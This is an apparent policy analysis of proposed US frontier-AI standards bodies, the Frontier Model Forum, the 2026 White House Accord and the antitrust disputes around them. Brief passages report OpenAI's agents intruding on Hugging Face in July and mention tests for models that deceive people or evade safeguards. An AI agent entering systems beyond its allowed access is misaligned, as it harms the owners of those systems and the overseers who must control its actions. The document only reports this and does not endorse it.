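In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most capable models. ANI's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* quotes the proposal at length. It would work in four steps:

1. **Deciding who is covered.** The body would choose a set of benchmarks. A model that scored highly enough would count as frontier-class, even if its developer was foreign or let anyone download it.
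2. **Early access.** Developers would voluntarily give the body their models up to 30 days before release.
3. **Testing.** The body would check for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would update the tests every quarter at first and later write its own secret ones.
4. **Making it compulsory.** Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

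The body would get most of its money from industry, and the federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why Chinese companies would submit to an American body, and noted that Hassabis offered only one incentive, access to the US market. A voluntary body can't keep anyone out of the market, so that incentive doesn't exist until the fourth step. The proposal therefore needs a mandate to reach the developers least willing to take part.

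Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already in talks about a safety standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a body based on Hassabis's proposal.

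By late September, the plan had lost its most important feature, federal oversight. Stan reported that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration and that the companies had decided to go ahead anyway. The Standards Authority would still follow FINRA's model, but it would have no statutory backing and no supervisor.

The Standards Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a developer that ignored those standards. The companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive and hoped to launch around the new year, but by early December neither they nor a major news outlet appeared to have confirmed the launch.

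Meta reportedly opposes the plan. It belongs to the Forum and has made safety promises to the White House, but those arrangements leave each company in charge of its own controls. The Standards Authority would let Meta's rivals write standards for its models. Meta could reasonably object to that, though it might just want to spend less on outside testing. It could ignore the Standards Authority unless a government or a large customer made the Authority's approval a condition of doing business.

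### Overlap with the Forum and with governments

The Standards Authority could take over some of the Forum's work. The Forum writes advice on testing, and its August 2025 report covers third-party assessments. If the Authority sets standards on the same subjects, companies will have little use for the Forum's advice. The Forum would keep its system for exchanging warnings, which is not among the Authority's reported functions.

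Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make up half of the Forum's membership. Assuming all six members pay equal dues, those three provide about $1.5 million of its $3 million. They could easily afford to fund both the Forum and the Standards Authority, but their experts' time is scarcer. A security engineer who spends a week each month on the Authority has a week less for the Forum. The Forum could therefore decline because its members prefer a newer voluntary body, and an observer could easily blame the decline on regulation.

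Expanding the Forum would have been simpler. Its executive director, Meserole, told Congress in June that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He meant channels for sharing information, but the argument applies to standards too. One possible reason for not expanding the Forum is that Meta has a seat on its board. Another is that the companies control the Forum completely, so a new body with independent directors might be more credible.

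The US government already asks developers to submit models for testing about a month before release, according to ITPro. If the Standards Authority did its own tests, a developer might have to give the same model to two testers in the same month. Sharing the results would avoid the duplication, but government testers may use classified information that they can't pass on.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to develop safety practices with industry, some of which could later become formal standards. The Institute isn't seeking to impose requirements, but if its free guidance is good enough, members may see less reason to pay the Forum to write similar guidance.

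### The antitrust dispute

A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, are nearly always illegal under American antitrust law. Courts usually judge technical standards less strictly, by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition.

The companies planning the Standards Authority reportedly disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. Anthropic has asked for one, while OpenAI thinks it is unnecessary. The answer depends on what the body does. An agreement on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons leaves each developer free to decide what to sell and when. An agreement to delay new models would carry much more antitrust risk because it restricts what customers can buy. Hassabis's proposal included both shared testing and the possibility that the body would coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became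 serious enough.

A government waiver would also give the companies only partial protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can say they don't intend to challenge a plan, but they can't stop a competitor or a state from suing. A private lawsuit from X led the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to close within two days. Only Congress could give the companies a full exemption.

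A 2004 act gives standards organisations some protection. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of an organisation's work and, if the organisation has notified the government of that work, limits the damages it may have to pay. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. A body run by three leading developers would struggle to show a balance of interests. The act protects only the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face the usual triple damages.

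Meserole took a more cautious position than Anthropic or OpenAI. He asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, but did not ask for an exemption.

Cohere, which competes with the three companies, objects to the plan itself. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

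Companies have used safety standards against competitors before. In 1980 a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in the electrical code that most American states and cities followed. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the main steel producer could be liable under antitrust law. Anyone could join the association, so open membership alone doesn't prevent this kind of abuse.

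Hassabis's proposal would exempt Cohere while its models stayed below the frontier. The rules would start to apply once it had nearly caught up, when the leading companies would most want to slow it down. But the proposal also included seats for independent experts and open-source developers, and a threshold based on published benchmarks would be harder to manipulate than a vote. Gomez also has a commercial interest in the argument, since a smaller company may find compulsory testing harder to afford. Cohere signed the EU Code, so he doesn't seem to oppose safety commitments in general.

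Federal oversight would have made the antitrust problem easier to solve. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the stock exchanges' fixed commissions did not break antitrust law, because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. An executive order probably couldn't have given the AI companies the same protection, since the exchanges' immunity came from a statute. A law such as the FRONTIER Act could provide it if it gave an industry body a supervised role. The Standards Authority's lack of a mandate is therefore one of its weaknesses.

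### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines at first. Officials and company representatives set some on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

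- **By 31 December 2026**, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company should have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

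The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They should also monitor models in certain "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which cites reporting by Semafor. A company could therefore have an auditor in place on 31 December without an agreed definition of what the auditor should check.

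The audit promise comes a year before Illinois makes audits compulsory. If the companies keep it, they will have auditors, contracts and some experience by 2028, which should make the state's requirement cheaper to meet. The promise also creates immediate demand for a body that can say who is qualified to audit an AI developer. The Standards Authority could do that if it opens in time, but the companies may have to choose their first auditors without it.

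Under the Accord, each of the six companies makes promises to the White House. The Accord doesn't create a shared organisation, and its deadlines don't require the companies to exchange warnings or agree on common tests. The table compares the companies behind each arrangement.

| Companies | Frontier Model Forum | EU Code (August 2025) | Planning the Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
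| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Safety chapter only | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Mistral | No | Yes | No | No |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all four. Much of the apparent growth in voluntary work therefore comes from the same three companies making more promises, so counting agreements exaggerates how far the work has spread.

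In November, a different group signed a later pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The signatories were ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, and six countries, including Canada and France. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the US government had not signed. Like the Accord, the pledge had no clear means of enforcement.

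### Did the new rules cause this activity?

The timing suggests that the existing duties were not the main reason companies did more together. The Forum published nothing for five months just after the EU's duties began. Hassabis made his proposal more than six months after California's law took effect, and the Accord followed in September. If the duties had directly encouraged joint work, some sign of it should have appeared earlier.

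The Forum's publications don't show much demand for help with compliance either. Only two of the eight it released from January to July 2026 deal closely with legal duties, one on managing cyber risks in safety frameworks and the other on reporting incidents. The Forum may give its members more practical advice in private, but they also have many lawyers of their own to advise them.

Serious incidents explain part of the activity. The Accord's promise about models entering systems "in unexpected ways" closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. Incidents have also encouraged governments to propose stricter rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia announced its plan for compulsory duties on the same day it released the recommendations of a review into the OpenAI agent's intrusion. The government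 called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. The review suggested exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, but the announcement of the new duties did not mention limits on how officials could use incident reports.

The Hugging Face attack didn't prompt Hassabis's proposal for a standards body. ANI had reported the proposal by 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and five days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The attack may still have made Google's competitors keener to join.

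The threat of federal action fits the timing better. ITPro reports that the White House had temporarily banned exports of two of Anthropic's models over security concerns before Hassabis published his proposal. Members of Congress had also released the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act by then. Companies had good reason to show that they could organise testing themselves, as the theory of regulatory threat predicts. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which made a federal law more likely, and the Accord's signatories agreed to deadlines a month later. However, the White House had its own reasons to show that voluntary promises were working.

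Hassabis wanted the tests to become compulsory, so his plan wasn't simply an attempt to avoid regulation. Like DuPont with CFCs, Google might gain from a rule that also binds its rivals, even if it fears a badly written law.

All six members of the Forum operate in both Europe and California, so researchers have no unaffected members to compare them with. The duties have also been light so far. For most of the period in the first table, the European Commission could not yet enforce the EU rules, so a Forum member could break them without risking a fine. The Forum has kept its members, but officials had barely started to enforce the laws, so this was a much easier test than the ones the Lending Standards Board failed and INPO passed.
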